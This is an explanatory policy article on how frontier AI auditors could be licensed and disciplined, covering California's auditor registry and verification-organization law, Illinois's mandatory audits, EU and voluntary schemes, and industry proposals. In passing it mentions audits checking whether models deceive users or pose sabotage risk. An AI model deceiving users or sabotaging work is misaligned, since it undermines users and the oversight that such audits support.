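# Licensing and Disciplining Frontier AI Auditors Through Professional Bodies

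## What would a disciplinary body for AI auditors do?

In a frontier AI audit, outside auditors examine one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, or the company that trains it. They compare what they find with stated criteria and report a conclusion that customers, insurers, investors and regulators can rely on. A disciplinary body decides who may act as an auditor, or at least who may carry its credential, and punishes auditors who work dishonestly or badly. Doctors, lawyers and accountants have long answered to such bodies, but the idea is recent for AI auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which sets out how these audits should work, recommends that policymakers create institutions including an "auditor of auditors".

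### What an audit examines

Auditors may examine a model, the safeguards around it, or the company's conduct. When they audit a model, they assess, for instance, how much it could help someone who wants to build a biological weapon, or whether it tends to deceive its users. To audit safeguards, they attack the filters, refusals and monitoring that should stop misuse, and see what gets through. In an audit of the company, they examine who decides that a system is safe enough to release, how well the company protects its models from theft, and how it uses systems that it keeps in-house. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the company as a whole, because a system can do harm without being released to the public and a test of one component can mislead about the rest.

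Audits are narrower in practice. According to the same paper, most outside evaluators at the start of 2026 could only send queries to a model and read the answers, as any customer can. They rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. They focused on what models can do and paid little attention to how companies govern themselves. In one of the fuller exercises, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by two of its Claude models, with access to evaluation results and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues place that review at the lowest of four levels of assurance, and they think the top two are not yet feasible.

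The field of dedicated frontier safety evaluation probably had a few hundred full-time employees. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specializes in deception by AI systems, had 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had over 100 technical staff.

### Why an auditor may go easy

Most of these evaluators work under private contracts with the developers they examine. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study of the AI assurance trade for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, calls an auditor with such a contract "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for reviewers who have none. By that definition, much of what the industry calls third-party evaluation is second-party.

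Even when the fee does not depend on the result, an auditor that hopes to be rehired next year has a reason to soften this year's report. The standard cautionary example from accounting is Arthur Andersen, which was earning about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for consulting work for it before the scandal that brought Enron down. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of the auditor's fees. Few companies train frontier models, so a specialist auditor would struggle to stay under that limit.

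Even a nonprofit evaluator that refuses all fees depends on the developer for access. The developer decides which outsiders see an unreleased model, for how long, and often what they may publish. An evaluator whose report embarrasses the developer may not be invited to test the next model. Brundage and colleagues describe this as a risk of the arrangement, without accusing any particular evaluator.

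Insurers, an industry levy or a regulator's fund could pay for audits instead of the company being audited. That would reduce the auditor's financial dependence on the company, but it would not solve the access problem unless the law also guaranteed access. The evidence on these alternatives is thin, and Brundage and colleagues recommend none of them yet. Professional discipline, by contrast, gives the auditor something to lose by being lenient, provided that the disciplinary body has a real chance of finding out.

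### Five jobs

Suppose an auditor reports that a developer's safeguards reliably block requests for help with dangerous pathogens. A disciplinary body could influence that report at five points, the earliest before the auditor agrees to do the audit.

At admission, the body checks an applicant's knowledge and independence and then grants or refuses a credential. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic tier that covers AI systems, audit method and ethics, plus endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity. The auditor in the example would need the biosecurity endorsement, or a subcontractor who had it.

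The body also sets standards for how hard auditors must attack a safeguard before calling it reliable, what records they must keep, and which financial ties they must disclose. A precise checklist lets developers tailor their work to the listed items and lazy auditors tick boxes, but loose wording lets developers shop around for a favorable opinion. Standards in most fields also take years to revise, while AI capabilities change within months. Brundage and colleagues recommend setting general goals that last and revising the detailed practices often.

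The body routinely inspects the files of some finished audits, whether or not anyone has complained. It might also ask another auditor to repeat the work with the same access and see whether the two agree. Repeating an audit looks harder for AI than for company accounts. The developer may have altered the model within days of the original audit, and the repeat needs the developer's cooperation, which a body for auditors may have no authority to require. Inspection then depends heavily on the records that the original auditor kept.

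An investigation, by contrast, starts from a suspicion. A whistleblower may come forward, an inspection may go badly, or someone may get a pathogen recipe out of a model that was supposed to be safe. To find out what the auditor did and knew, investigators need documents and testimony, some of it confidential to the developer.

The final step is a sanction, which can range from a reprimand to loss of the credential. Between these are compulsory retraining, fines, limits on the kinds of work an auditor may accept, and suspension. In serious cases, the body can also refer the case to a public authority.

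### License, registration, certification, accreditation

The consequences of losing a credential depend on its type, and people use the names of the types loosely. A license is legal permission that a person must have to do the work, so a doctor who loses hers must stop treating patients. Registration is entry on an official list, such as California's registry of AI auditors, and may or may not involve a test of competence. It is in effect a license where the law bars anyone not on the list from doing the work. For example, an accounting firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US overseer of listed companies' auditors, before auditing a listed company.

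Certification is a body's statement that a person, process or product meets its standard, and people may work without it. For example, many privacy specialists hold a certificate from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, but nobody needs one to practice. Accreditation is formal recognition that an organization is competent to test, audit or certify. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredits medical laboratories, among others. The public often confuses these terms. Groves and colleagues cite a UK survey in which 53 percent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools need certification before they reach the market.

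### Three designs

A legislature can create a statutory body, such as a state medical board, and give it the power to license or punish practitioners. Its orders bind practitioners whether or not they agreed to its rules, and it can end their careers. If the body is an ordinary government agency, it must recruit on government pay, which makes it harder to hire experts who could work for an AI company.

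A voluntary body has only the power its members give it. It can expel an auditor and withdraw a credential, but the auditor can keep working for any client still willing to hire them. Some parts of this design already exist in AI auditing. BABL AI and ForHumanity train and certify AI auditors under their own programs. METR, RAND and six other organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and it has issued a standard on evaluators' independence, access and disclosure. Such credentials carry more weight when insurers or government purchasers require them.

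A private body with powers under statute falls between these. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for example, licenses and disciplines American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, run as a nonprofit so that it can pay well and move fast. The government would approve its standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the PCAOB, which Congress created in 2002 after accountants' self-regulation had failed to prevent the Enron scandal.

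### Whom to punish, and for what

A disciplinary body has to decide whether to discipline individual auditors or firms. The practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed thought an AI auditor needs technical skill, legal knowledge and an understanding of risk management. They thought hardly anyone has all three in depth, so they wanted teams to do the work. That makes the firm a natural unit to discipline, since it puts the team together, sets the budget and has the relationship with the client.

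A disciplinary body should be able to punish both audit firms and individual auditors. Otherwise, an auditor who invented results could resign and start again elsewhere, or a firm that gave her only four days for the job and hinted at what the client hoped to hear could replace her and carry on. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting both firms and individuals, and making a lead auditor responsible for the whole engagement, including the work of subcontractors. They cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings. In a field this small, one organization of 20 people may hold much of the expertise on a given risk, so suspending it may leave nobody to do the next audit.

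The reason for a failure matters as much as who committed it. If someone gets round the pathogen safeguards discussed earlier a month after the audit, the auditor may have lied, either by reporting tests it never ran or by hiding a shareholding in the developer. That calls for removal, and perhaps prosecution. Or the auditor may have been incompetent, and run tests so weak that any specialist would have known they proved little. Retraining, supervision or a bar on that kind of work may then be enough, with removal for those who do not improve.

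An auditor may do everything a careful specialist would have done and still miss an attack that nobody had thought of. Testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Brundage and colleagues point out that the worst behavior an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. Financial auditors have long faced a version of this problem. They promise "reasonable assurance", which much of the public takes as a guarantee. If a disciplinary body punished honest misses, auditors would have good reason to turn down the riskiest systems or hedge their reports until they were useless. It should instead change the standard so that the next auditor tries the missed attack.

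All this requires the body to judge conduct by what a competent auditor would have done at the time, so someone has to know what that would have been.

### Is AI auditing a profession yet?

One reason to discipline auditors is that buyers usually cannot tell a good audit from a bad one. Groves and colleagues argue that shared training, codes of conduct and credentials would help, and nearly all of their interviewees favored some form of accreditation or certification. They also conclude that any certification scheme will need a way to enforce its rules against malpractice, and two interviewees wanted regulators to do the enforcing. This seems right, because a credential that nobody can lose shows little more than that the holder once passed a course. Many practitioners said they do the work for ethical reasons, but Groves and colleagues doubt that such motives alone would withstand pressure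 from clients who want a quick and favorable answer.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) reaches a compatible view from nine case studies of auditing in high-risk industries. It recommends that private auditors, under public oversight, audit governance and security and run the simpler model tests, and that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests. The study compares who does the auditing in each industry but does not measure whose audits are better, so it shows that public oversight of private auditors is a familiar arrangement but not how well it works.

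The main doubt is whether AI auditing is a profession that a body could discipline. The best evidence for this doubt comes from the same interviews, in which Groves and colleagues found no coherent set of activities that counts as AI assurance. Several interviewees with a background in fields like finance insisted that "audit" has a precise regulatory meaning, while others used it as a convenient label for whatever services they sold. One practitioner said that methods for evaluating autonomous "agentic" systems are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. An auditor complained that a company can satisfy parts of ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, with almost no effort or with an enormous amount, and that both count equally. Asked who should certify auditors, many interviewees suggested their own organization. Another worry was that experienced people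 would not bother with a certificate, so holding one would mark the holder as a beginner. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) likewise finds that AI auditing lacks the established tools, metrics and expertise of financial auditing.

*Going pro?* is based on 15 interviews conducted from November 2024 to February 2025, which covered hiring algorithms as well as frontier models. Several interviewees had a stake in certification, so their enthusiasm for credentials is weaker evidence than their admission that people in the field cannot agree on what the field does, which goes against their interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's later standard settles some questions about independence and disclosure but does little to settle what makes a good test.

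A body that inspects audits needs inspectors who could do the audits themselves. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees for their part in AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues counted about that many people in the entire specialist field. A new body would therefore have to recruit from the auditors it oversees or train people from outside the field. Brundage and colleagues suggest universities as a source of auditors, and universities might also supply inspectors.

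These doubts matter much more for some charges than for others. A body could write rules now against reporting tests that were never run, concealing payments or destroying records, and punish auditors who break them, because proving these acts doesn't require a settled science of evaluation. Except in the grossest cases, though, charges of incompetence require some agreement on what competent work looks like. A body that brought them too early might only be punishing one school of evaluators for not working like another.

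## What rules do AI auditors face today?

As of October 2026, very few rules are in force. An American auditor doesn't need anyone's permission to examine a frontier developer, and no state runs a disciplinary scheme for AI auditors. Two states have passed laws that will change this in stages. From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but it has not assigned anyone to discipline those auditors. By January 1, 2029, California will open a registry from which it can remove bad auditors, but it does not require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

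### California's registry

California's Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) became chapter 178 of the state's 2026 statutes on September 9. The enacted text, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up an AI Auditor Registry on its website. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has set up for an AI system and that are "necessary for compliance with state law".

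Applicants pay an annual fee and submit their name and contact details, the California laws under which they conduct audits, any certificates they hold, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must refer to the standards they apply and explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate or reliable. Applicants take no exam and need no minimum experience, and the act has no provision for rejecting someone who files the paperwork but does not know the work. The agency may adopt further standards of competence, so it could add an exam later by regulation. For now, the registry works as a license only in that it excludes auditors who have not registered. The agency must post a notice that it does not endorse anyone on the list.

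The conduct rules are more demanding. A registered auditor may not take an audit if it has a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable audit fee alone does not count. It may not evaluate a system or control that it helped to design or operate. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with real responsibility for the matter under audit. The audit team must collectively have the necessary skills. Auditors must also follow widely recognized industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and few are available for frontier AI.

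At the end of the audit, the auditor gives the company a signed report that describes the results, the evidence for them, and any gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

The final act places weaker limits than earlier drafts on auditors going to work for the companies they audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a version that barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version bars individuals from seeking or negotiating such a job while they are taking part in the audit, but they may do so the day after it ends. The 2025 draft also expressly prohibited knowing misrepresentations in audit reports. The final act omits that clause, though an auditor who invents results would still breach the duties to exercise objective judgment and to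 document the basis of its findings.

### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a developer promises in its published safety framework that staff will review suspicious internal uses of its models every week. An auditing firm reports that the reviews take place, but one of the firm's employees knows that nobody at the firm looked at the review records. She reports this through the agency's website, as any member of the public could. If she has reasonable cause for her belief, the firm may not retaliate against her or use her employment contract to keep her quiet.

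The agency can then decide whether to investigate. It can obtain information that is reasonably necessary to determine whether the firm broke the rules. The act does not explicitly let it compel testimony or demand the developer's records, which could show whether the reviews happened, so the agency relies heavily on the firm's own files. In this example, the firm would violate the act if it had no documents to support its finding, because the act required it to keep them.

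If the agency finds a violation, it has grounds to remove the firm from the registry. It must first send written notice of the basis for removal and give the firm a reasonable opportunity to "cure or contest" it. A firm can cure an out-of-date registration by updating it. It is less clear how a firm could cure a report on reviews it never checked, since customers or insurers may already have relied on the report. The firm could redo the audit properly, but the agency would have to decide whether that is enough. The agency also decides how a firm may contest a removal, and the act does not specify a hearing, a standard of proof or an appeal.

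If the firm loses, the agency removes it from the register, and the firm may no longer do covered audits in California. The agency can also refer the case to the state's Attorney General or another enforcement authority. AB 1405 sets no fines, so the Attorney General would have to rely on another law, perhaps the state's general statute against unfair business practices.

Removal is the only sanction that the act lets the agency impose on its own. The agency cannot reprimand or suspend an auditor or limit the kinds of work it may take, and the act sets no rule on when a removed auditor may apply again. Because there are so few specialist firms, the agency may often take no action rather than remove one.

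It is also unclear what would happen to the person who wrote the false finding. Both individuals and firms can register, but some passages in the act seem to assume that a registered firm assigns its own staff to audits. If those staff don't have to register individually, the person responsible could move to another registered firm.

A more basic weakness is that the process starts with a complaint. The act provides for no routine inspections, and the agency gains the power to investigate when it receives a report. Outsiders rarely see enough of an audit to know that it was bad. The developer sees more but has no reason to complain about a lenient auditor. In practice, the registry will depend on whistleblowers inside audit firms, and some of these firms are so small that it would not be hard to guess who complained.

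### The separate route for accountants

Licensed accountants must register too, but a different body oversees them. AB 1405 treats them as meeting its independence rules if they follow California's accountancy law and the conduct code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's national association. A similar provision covers the contents of their reports.

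Suppose the firm in the example had been an accounting firm in good standing. After determining that the firm had violated the act, the agency would notify both the firm and the California Board of Accountancy, the state body that licenses accountants. The board would then have to investigate under its existing procedures and report its findings, and any action it took, to the agency. The agency, by contrast, can choose whether to investigate. The accountants would also have more to lose, because the board can take away the license the rest of their practice depends on.

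This is the only point at which either California statute subjects an AI auditor to an established disciplinary body. The board already has procedures and experience that the agency will have to build from nothing. The board knows what counts as adequate evidence in an audit of a company's controls, but it is much more doubtful that its investigators could judge an attack on a model's safeguards.

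The act excludes accountants' cases from the agency's general power to investigate complaints, yet the board's duty begins only once the agency has "determined" that an accountant broke the rules. The act doesn't explain how the agency should determine this without investigating. It is also unclear whether the agency could still remove an accountant from the registry after the board had decided on a lighter penalty. Until regulations settle these points, an accounting firm and a specialist evaluator could face quite different consequences for the same misconduct on the same audit.

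### Which frontier audits does the registry cover?

AB 1405 has no special rules for frontier AI, so which frontier audits it covers depends on what other laws require of developers. The main one is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. AB 1405 almost certainly covers an audit of whether a developer follows its framework, because the audit would examine processes that state law requires. It might also cover a review of a developer's own risk report, like METR's review of Anthropic's, if the framework promises such reports.

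A test of how much a model could help someone build a biological weapon probably does not count as a covered audit, because the tester is examining the model rather than the company's controls. Even if the framework promises that outsiders will run such tests, the tester is carrying out one of the controls rather than auditing it. Attacks on safeguards are harder to classify. A filter that the framework promises is arguably a system the developer needs to comply with the law, so someone hired to check whether it works might be doing a covered audit.

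The agency or a court may not share these readings of the wording. If the readings are right, much of what frontier evaluators do today falls outside the registry. California could remove an evaluator from the registry for a dishonest audit of a developer's controls, and the evaluator could still test the same developer's models for dangerous capabilities.

In 2025 the definition was narrower still. It covered only audits required by state statute, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that no statute required them. In *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still found no enacted California bill that required independent audits of AI systems. It suggested that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit, by what standards, and with what accountability. Business groups had argued against audit requirements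 on much the same grounds, calling the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". Under the old definition, the registry might have opened with nothing to regulate. The enacted version also covers voluntary audits, so the state can start regulating auditors before it decides whether to require audits.

It is also unclear whether AB 1405 covers audits under the Illinois law. "State law" in AB 1405 probably means California law, since applicants must list the California laws under which they work. But the two states' duties on frontier developers are so similar that one audit could serve both. AB 1405 also provides that it will not impede or "otherwise affect" audits required under another statute that becomes operative before AB 1405's own effective dates. The Illinois audits begin a year before California's ban on unregistered auditors, so an auditor could argue that this clause exempts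 them altogether. The agency could reply that the legislature had only California statutes in mind. If the auditor won, the registry would not cover the annual frontier audits that Illinois requires.

### A higher tier that nobody has to use

California passed a companion law on the same day, Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), now chapter 179, which creates a more selective status for auditors. An independent verification organization (IVO) is an AI auditor that the state designates as having shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to assess them. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the application requirements, selection criteria, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

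An applicant will have to go through what amounts to a form of accreditation. It will submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, with enough documentation for the agency to check them. The agency must consider at least whether the applicant can assess risks, has people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result.

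The procedures for suspension or termination must take six matters into account:

- failures to adhere to appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- failure to keep adequate documentation
- conduct that reasonably calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question
- lapses in cybersecurity

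The legislature attached no penalty to any of these, so the agency will have to decide how much weight to give each one. Competence will be the hardest to judge while evaluators disagree about methods. Cybersecurity belongs on the list because an auditor with access to an unreleased model or a developer's security plans is a target for thieves.

As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, the June 2026 version of the bill had a similar list, without cybersecurity, for suspending or removing any registered AI auditor. The enacted version applies only to IVOs. California therefore provides for suspending members of this small elite tier but not auditors in the general registry, where most will presumably be. An IVO that loses its designation could apparently continue as an ordinary registered auditor, since neither act links the IVO list to the general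 registry.

The value of an IVO designation will depend on buyers. SB 813 expressly leaves developers free not to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit. An audit under one of its recognized standards can count as evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, but it does not decide the case; the legislature abandoned an earlier plan to give developers stronger legal protection. Losing the designation could ruin a firm if insurers or government purchasers begin to insist on IVOs, but otherwise may have little effect.

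SB 813, as enacted, gives the work of setting AI standards to the Government Operations Agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know things that the agency's staff do not, but they will also be advising on who is fit to audit their employers. Earlier versions of the bill would have created a seven-member state commission instead, and some news reports have wrongly said that the law does so. The commission's members would have included the Attorney General, the president of the Board of Accountancy, and representatives of AI businesses, workers and civil society. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for so many uses of AI.

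As of early October 2026, both acts were about a month old, and the deadlines for the details were more than a year away. How California disciplines AI auditors will depend heavily on those details, especially what counts as an "appropriate" standard and how an accused auditor can contest a finding.

### Illinois: compulsory audits, unregulated auditors

Illinois became the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that it was the first state to require outside audits of them. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to hire a third party each year to check whether they have complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks. The requirement applies to developers that have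 trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A column in The Korea Times (2026) praised the law but pointed out that it leaves open who will perform the audits. The law requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses the auditor without needing anyone's approval.

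The reference to generally accepted auditing standards may favor accounting firms. In the United States, the phrase usually means the rules for auditing financial statements, and frontier safety has no equally settled set. An accounting firm could hire a few safety specialists and claim to meet both the expertise and the standards requirements. A specialist evaluator would have the expertise but might struggle to show which generally accepted standards it had followed.

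The law's conflict-of-interest rules are looser than California's. It does not expressly prohibit an auditor from evaluating a control that it designed, or from assigning someone to the audit who left the developer a month earlier. The report must disclose the conflicts of the people involved and the procedures for managing those conflicts, so readers may learn of such ties. The lead auditor must sign the report, so there is a named person to hold responsible.

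The act gives nobody a special power to hold the auditor responsible. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a developer for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit performed, and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties don't apply to an auditor who performs an audit dishonestly. An accountant could still lose an accounting license, and a serious fraud might lead to a lawsuit or prosecution under other law. For a nonprofit evaluator with no professional license, the most likely penalty is that no developer hires it again, which does little to deter leniency.

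Even a disciplinary body created later could have trouble investigating these audits. The auditor is entitled to all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These restrictions have good security reasons, but they may leave the auditor with almost no record of what it examined. California has a ten-year rule on keeping documents, so a single audit meant to satisfy both states would have to reconcile that rule with these restrictions.

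### New York and the European Union

New York nearly required audits before Illinois did. A December 2025 account on Mondaq, a legal news site, still described an annual independent audit as part of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The final version dropped the audit, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the last amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

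On outside evaluation, the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* keeps only a duty of disclosure. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when it releases a model, summarize how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting little or no involvement. The act sets no qualifications for evaluators, and its penalties fall on developers. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. It might use that power to make developers disclose who their evaluators are and what they were paid, but a duty to hire auditors would probably need new legislation.

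Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. The California registry probably doesn't cover this kind of work, which tests the models themselves. The code makes exceptions if a model is "similarly safe" to another already shown to comply with the code, or if the developer searches for a qualified evaluator and cannot appoint one.

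Here too the developer picks the evaluator and makes the first judgment of whether it is qualified. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine developers, but the code does not give evaluators a license that could be taken away. The think tank interface has urged the EU's AI Office to set up an accreditation scheme that oversees evaluators' competence and independence. It also wanted developers to search for four weeks before claiming the second exception.

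That exception would make it awkward to discipline evaluators. If an accreditation body suspended one of the few organizations able to test for a given risk, developers could more easily show that no qualified evaluator was available and release their models without outside evaluation. A European scheme would need a way to continue evaluations during a suspension, for example by letting the suspended evaluator work under supervision.

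### Voluntary schemes

The White House has endorsed outside auditing without making it law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on what it calls "super intelligence". The accord is voluntary, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. A voluntary accord cannot by itself give that person legal power to bar an auditor from practice. The signatories could agree not to hire an auditor who had behaved badly, but they are also the companies the auditor is supposed to judge.

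In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. The department saw the most promise in professional certification but thought it was too early for a regulated profession. It planned instead to convene interested groups to work on a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. A voluntary code will do little about the worst auditors, because they can decline to sign it.

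One private arrangement already allows AI auditors to be sanctioned. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify companies' AI management systems under ISO 42001. National accreditation bodies, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, can use it to assess those certifiers, and can suspend or withdraw accreditation from any that fall short. A certifier sanctioned this way can legally keep working, but may lose clients who want an accredited certificate.

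These certifiers check a company's management system, which is its set of policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI. A frontier AI developer can have all of these in good order while its model remains easy to misuse. An accreditation body can discipline a certifier who skips required steps, but it has much less power to discipline one who follows every step and learns almost nothing about whether the model is safe.

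## What bodies have been proposed to oversee AI auditors?

Neither California nor Illinois has assigned anyone to routinely inspect frontier AI auditors' work. The main proposals to fill this gap differ over who should be in charge. A group of researchers wants a nonprofit whose standards the government would approve. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning a body that would operate without government oversight. A bipartisan bill in Congress would have the Department of Commerce license some auditors directly. At the end of September 2026, all three were still plans.

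### The "auditor of auditors"

Brundage and colleagues propose splitting the work between an accreditation program and a nonprofit oversight body. Organizations that already evaluate AI could set up the accreditation program, which would include tiers and endorsements, without waiting for a law. Policymakers would have to create the oversight body. Most of its board would come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and its funding would come from a mix of sources.

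Small firms could join the accreditation program. Suppose four security researchers start a firm that attacks models' defenses against hackers. They might earn the basic credential and a cybersecurity endorsement, but they could not audit a whole developer alone, because none of them knows anything about biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues would let such firms work as subcontractors or join a consortium with other specialists.

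The four levels of assurance proposed by Brundage and colleagues would also help a disciplinary body, because they record how much an auditor claimed to have checked. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it. At the next, it gets more confidential information, takes less on trust, and examines the whole company. At the highest, it could rule out serious deception by the company. If a developer lied about its safeguards, an auditor who had promised only the lowest level may have done nothing wrong, but one who had claimed a higher level would have to explain why it believed the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a starting point for frontier AI generally and the next level soon for the most advanced companies.

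They also want every finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when those assumptions stop being true. An auditor could then defend itself by showing that the developer had changed the model after the audit. Without stated assumptions, a disciplinary panel might struggle to tell whether an audit was done badly or had become outdated.

The proposal is stricter about independence than California's registry, because it would impose a waiting period on people who move between auditing and the AI industry in either direction. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer cannot shop around for the least demanding auditor.

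The proposal names only one sanction for the oversight body, revoking an auditor's accreditation, though it leaves room for "other means". It also calls for the accreditation program to have ways of holding auditors accountable. A legislature would therefore have to decide which institution hears a case first and whether one can punish an auditor the other has cleared. It would also have to decide whether developers may hire unaccredited auditors.

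Some oversight could start sooner through public assessments of existing audits and auditors, which Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund. An auditor could not lose a license over a poor assessment, but an insurer could refuse to rely on that auditor's reports. The assessors would also build up a collection of completed, independently checked frontier audits, which no disciplinary body has yet.

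Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that would presumably need accreditation, including METR and Apollo Research. Their support counts in the proposal's favor, since the body could punish their own employers. But their employers could also benefit from strict entry requirements, which could keep out competitors. A board of outsiders would help, but it would still depend on evaluators to explain what good work looks like.

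### A board to keep the standards current

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) propose a permanent AI Audit Standards Board that would keep revising audit methods. They are more worried about standards than about auditors, and argue that writing fixed standards for AI audits is actively harmful because the standards multiply, contradict one another and soon go out of date.

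They argue that an audit can quickly miss relevant risks. Developers change systems after release, larger models can have abilities that nobody predicted, users find new uses for a model, and other technologies can make the same model more dangerous. Their best example is AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that used multiple instances of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Nobody had tested for this ability because people had assumed that a model which only produced text could not have it.

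The board would direct auditors to examine the whole process of building an AI system, including the training data, the company's governance and its staff's attitude to safety. Manheim and colleagues compare this to medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors cannot judge safety from the finished product alone. They also want people harmed by AI systems, whom standards committees rarely hear from, to have a say.

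The board would mainly write standards, so another body might have to admit auditors and punish those who ignored the standards. Constant revision would make punishing auditors harder. Suppose an auditor finishes its work in April, the board adds a new test in June, and someone complains in September that the auditor never ran it. A fair panel would have to apply the April standards, so the board would need to keep a dated record of every version, and auditors would need to record which one they used. If the board revised its standards every few weeks, an auditor could also plausibly argue that it had not had time to learn the new ones.

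### Associations and notified bodies

Practitioners have formed the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors to organize their profession and promote common standards. It covers algorithmic auditing in general, including both bias in hiring software and the safety of frontier models. No law requires AI auditors to join, so any code of conduct it adopts has the same weakness as the voluntary code planned in Britain.

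Another proposal is to accredit AI "gatekeepers" on the model of the European Union's notified bodies. Notified bodies are mostly private organizations that check certain products, such as medical devices, before manufacturers may sell them. A national authority designates each body and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The manufacturer pays for the check. The EU's AI Act already uses notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems, but not for general-purpose models.

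If a legislature extended this design to frontier AI, developers could not release a model until a gatekeeper had approved it. Losing its designation would end a gatekeeper's business in that market, a much stronger sanction than expulsion from an association. Developers would also have more to gain from a lenient gatekeeper, because a refusal would block the launch as well as embarrass them, and they could look for the most lenient one unless the authority assigned it. The authority would need enough expertise to notice when a gatekeeper had become too lenient, and every other proposal faces the same staffing problem.

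### The industry's plan

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI modeled on FINRA. He argued that new frontier models should have to meet a standard before release (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). The body would have US government backing and could be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organization (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August but remained DeepMind's chair, and The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that he planned to spend more time on policy.

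Hassabis's plan was mainly about developers and their models. The idea spread after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on September 12 for the industry to slow down, and Hassabis pointed to his own proposal in reply. On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described the body as self-regulatory and modeled on the American regulator of brokers.

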